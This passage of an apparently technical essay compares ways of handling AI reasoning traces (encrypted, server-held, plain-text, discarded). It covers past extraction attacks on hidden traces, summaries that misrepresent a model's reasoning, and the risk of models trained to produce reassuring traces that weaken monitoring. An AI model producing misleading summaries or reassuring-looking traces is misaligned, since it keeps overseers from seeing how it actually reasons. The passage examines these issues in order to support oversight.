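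The rule is harder to justify for rare edits with a good purpose. Suppose a tool returns a customer's medical record by mistake. If the developer deletes it from the middle of the history, all later thinking becomes invalid, which is probably for the best because that thinking may repeat the record. But a developer who corrects a wrong unit in a table loses just as much, and can't avoid this on the client's side.

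Developers with older accounts can find out what will break before they move to Fable 5.2. On models where they are exempt from the check, Anthropic can report which blocks would have failed while still passing them to the model. A week of reports from normal use should reveal most edits. OpenRouter similarly advises its Fable 5.1 customers to return thinking blocks unchanged and log any that Anthropic drops.

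Dropping failed blocks permanently is a poor substitute for fixing the program. Anthropic warns that this can increase output tokens significantly, because the model has to redo its reasoning. The client also has to send the setting with every request for the rest of the session, since the server removes the blocks only for the current request.

### Whether to encrypt reasoning at all

These restrictions would be largely unnecessary if providers returned reasoning in plain text, because there would be no hidden reasoning to extract. Providers would still need an authentication tag and some checks to keep reasoning from elsewhere out of a conversation.

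The commercial argument for encrypting reasoning traces is that they help competitors copy a model. Traces are better training material than answers, but small models have learned about as well from imitation traces. Encryption therefore makes copying less convenient and perhaps less effective, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much for the largest models.

Encryption also lets a model think about harmful material without disclosing it, as Opus 4.8 did with car theft. Providers could train models not to have such thoughts, but Panfilov and colleagues warn that this might make the trace less useful for monitoring. For the same reason, OpenAI left o1's traces uncensored and hid them from users.

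A provider can leave a trace uncensored and still show it to developers, as OpenAI does with its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show the raw trace to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's own instructions. A hospital or a bank could follow that advice. But almost anyone can open an API account, so the person requesting dangerous information may well be the developer. The argument for encryption is therefore strongest for models that can provide dangerous information that is hard to find elsewhere.

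This protection prevents users from seeing their own data and outside researchers from studying the models' reasoning. While the extraction attacks worked, researchers could read how leading models reasoned about their own alignment and about the program grading them. Panfilov and colleagues argue that many users could notice problems that a few researchers inside a company miss.

This is plausible, but it depends on people reading the traces and reporting what they find. If many people read them, companies would also have a reason to train models to produce reassuring traces. But if the traces stay hidden, outsiders have to trust the company to act on what it finds in them.

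### When a summary misleads

Summaries are supposed to give users some idea of the model's reasoning. An example from Panfilov and colleagues shows that a summary can be accurate in detail and still give the wrong impression.

The problem, from the 2025 AIME, came up earlier. It concerns a pentagon with sides of 14, 7, 24, 13 and 26 and two angles of 60°. Contestants have to find the smallest possible total distance from a point to the five corners. It is 38 + 19√3, and they submit the sum of the three numbers in it:

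38 + 19 + 3 = 60.

The summary that Anthropic returned for Opus 4.8 describes an orderly solution in which Opus uses the law of cosines to find two diagonals, 7√3 and 13√3, identifies two right-angled triangles and prepares to set up coordinates. In the recovered trace, Opus gives the answer before calculating the diagonals. It later tries to recall the minimum, gets as far as "38 +", and wrongly attributes the problem to a 2019 contest.

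Both versions give the correct diagonals, but someone who reads only the summary would conclude that Opus can solve unfamiliar geometry problems of this difficulty. If the answer came from Opus's memory, and not from Haiku's while Haiku wrote out the trace, Opus might fail on the same problem with a different side length. This matters for anyone who uses such problems to compare models.

Panfilov and colleagues report finding a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but give no count. Some traces are also hard to summarize faithfully. When they asked GPT-5 to think about an obscure topic in chemistry, the recovered trace consisted largely of phrases with words missing. A fluent summary would hide how hard this reasoning is to follow. Providers have both the traces and the summaries, so they could measure how often summaries leave out an important step and publish the result.

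For now, a summary is useful for showing a user what an agent is working on, but it isn't good evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Discarding traces, or opening old ones

Providers could avoid some of these problems by deleting reasoning after each turn. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, have a setting for whether old reasoning stays in the conversation. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that keeping reasoning traces private may not be worth the difficulty.

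Deleting the reasoning works well for a single question and answer, but a tool loop needs it until the turn ends. The provider could store the reasoning for those few minutes and then delete it. This way, the provider would never have to hand out a reasoning block, but a customer with zero data retention would have to accept the brief storage.

A provider can also ignore old reasoning without deleting it. Anthropic removes thinking from earlier turns before passing the conversation to Haiku 4.5, but its API still gives the client a thinking block for every response. In July 2026, newer Claude models could read those blocks. A policy of discarding reasoning protects users only if no copy remains in their logs.

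Panfilov and colleagues also suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Competitors would gain less from a model that is no longer among the best, and researchers could study traces from a system that many people had used. I think this is the better compromise for outside oversight, but it has two practical problems.

Providers retire their models quickly, so opening a model's reasoning after a delay may leave researchers little time to study it. Anthropic plans to retire Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, on 30 November 2026. If it had opened the model's reasoning after a year, researchers would have had about two months. To give them more time, Anthropic would have to keep the model available for longer, at least to researchers, as it offers to do on request for Opus 4.1.

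The other problem is that old blocks contain private data. A provider can safely return plain text for new requests to an old model if it warns developers first. But it must not publish the old key or decrypt existing blocks for anyone who asks, because that would expose the secrets in every log people have already shared. A model's traces may also become less candid if its developers know from the start that everyone will read them later.

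### Three decisions

Developers can choose the way of handling reasoning that suits each job. The table compares the four options for a coding tool that switches models, a hospital that requires zero data retention, and a team that publishes its agents' logs.

| Reasoning | Coding tool | Hospital | Published logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-held | Simple, but tied to one provider | Conflicts with zero data retention | The log contains only an identifier |
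| Encrypted | Survives some model switches | Allowed, but the hospital stores data it can't read | Useless to readers and possibly harmful |
| Plain text | Works across models, but few providers offer it | The hospital can inspect and control it | Readers can check it and the team can redact it |
| Discarded | Loses the plan during long tasks | Nothing to protect, but tool loops suffer | Nothing to leak or study |

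#### A coding tool that switches models

Suppose a coding tool uses Haiku 5.5 for small edits and Fable 5.2 for difficult bugs. Haiku finds the code that handles logins. The tool then switches to Fable, which can read Haiku's reasoning. Fable works out why logins fail, rejects two possible repairs and plans a third that affects four files. When the tool switches back to Haiku to save money, the server drops Fable's reasoning. Haiku can still read Fable's messages and the record of its actions, but not its reasons for rejecting the other repairs.

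The tool should keep the encrypted blocks and have Fable write a short handover note before each switch. The note should name the cause of the bug, the files to change and the repairs to avoid. A 500-token note costs $0.02 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens. The tool should ask for instructions that another programmer could follow rather than a copy of the hidden reasoning, which Anthropic may refuse to provide.

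The client should also keep sending Fable's blocks while Haiku is working, so that Fable can use them when the tool switches back. A switch is least disruptive between tasks, when no tool call is pending.

Keeping the reasoning on the server would simplify the client, but OpenAI applies the same model restrictions to it, and no other provider could read it. Keeping it as plain text would be ideal if all the models were open-weight. Discarding it is fine for renaming a variable, but not for a repair that takes 50 tool calls.

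The handover note is also useful when the reasoning is lost for other reasons. In the forum thread *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed*, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, told a customer that returning encrypted reasoning was unreliable for people who used GPT-5 models with their own API keys. Cursor had no date for a fix. A tool that keeps its plan in readable text can continue in such cases. It can also switch from Claude to GPT, which can't use Claude's reasoning blocks.

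#### A hospital with zero data retention

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to draft discharge letters. The agent looks up a patient's diagnoses, test results and medication, and a doctor approves the letter. The hospital doesn't allow the provider to keep any of this information.

That rules out ordinary server-held reasoning. Anthropic's new message threads delete a conversation within an hour of its last use, but they still store it until then, so the hospital would need explicit confirmation that its contract allows them. The hospital could still use encrypted reasoning, which OpenAI introduced for such customers. Anthropic's *확장된 사고를 통한 구축*, the Korean version of its guide, lists extended thinking as eligible for zero data retention.

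The choice of model is more restricted. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.2 and offers it under zero data retention only with express authorization. Its release notes mention no such requirement for Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Of these two, Sonnet 5.5 is safer if one of the hospital's logs leaks, because another organization can't read its blocks. The hospital should still check the retention terms for the exact model and cloud service it plans to use.

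Zero data retention also does not satisfy US health privacy law on its own. A US hospital needs a business associate agreement, a contract that governs how a supplier handles patient data. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI began letting eligible organizations accept its standard agreement online, but the agreement covers only certain services.

If the hospital uses a commercial model, it should keep the encrypted blocks only until the doctor approves the letter, which may mean overnight, and then delete them. Until then, it should protect them like patient records and exclude them from backups and error logs. The approved letter and a readable list of the records the agent consulted are better for the permanent file than the blocks, which nobody at the hospital can read.

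If the hospital uses GPT-6.2 and gives each doctor a separate safety identifier, the server will drop the reasoning when another doctor takes over the draft. This shouldn't matter much for a discharge letter, because the new doctor needs to check the visible draft and the records anyway.

An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would be better if it performs well enough in tests. The hospital could then search the traces for unnecessary patient details and delete the traces on its own schedule. Encrypting them with its own key would protect them from outsiders while keeping them readable to the hospital. The hospital would also have to maintain the computers and keep staff from reading traces they have no reason to see. If the best open-weight model makes more medical errors than the commercial one, those errors are probably a greater danger to patients than a short-lived encrypted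 block.

For a task without tool calls, such as simplifying the wording of a finished letter, the hospital should discard the reasoning immediately.

#### A team that publishes agent logs

Suppose a research team wants to publish 200 runs in which an agent tries to fix software bugs. Other researchers should be able to check the results, but the logs may contain passwords or personal data.

If the team used a commercial model, it should remove all encrypted reasoning and publish the visible messages, tool calls, tool results and final code after searching them for secrets. It can include the exact model name and the number of reasoning tokens, which help others compare costs. If it includes summaries, it should label them as summaries, not as a record of how the model solved the bugs.

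Account checks stop strangers from using the blocks on some models, but leaving the blocks in is still risky because the checks don't cover every model and a provider could change them. The best reason to publish the blocks is to let other researchers continue the run with its reasoning. Where the checks prevent this, the team loses almost nothing by removing the blocks.

The safest way to remove blocks is to export only the fields that the team knows it needs. A program that looks for known encrypted fields may miss one, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google name them differently and new features add more fields. With a list of permitted fields, an unfamiliar field is left out of the export.

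Server-held reasoning makes publication easier because the log contains an identifier instead of the reasoning itself. The team should still remove the identifier. However, readers can't check how the model reached its decisions. A team researching how the model makes decisions should use an open-weight model and publish its plain-text traces. Before release, it can search the traces for secrets, replace any password with a placeholder, and keep the rest of the trace.

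Discarding the reasoning during the run is reasonable only if the team doesn't need it for the task. Otherwise, the team would change the agent's behaviour, and perhaps its results, to solve a problem it can solve when exporting the logs.
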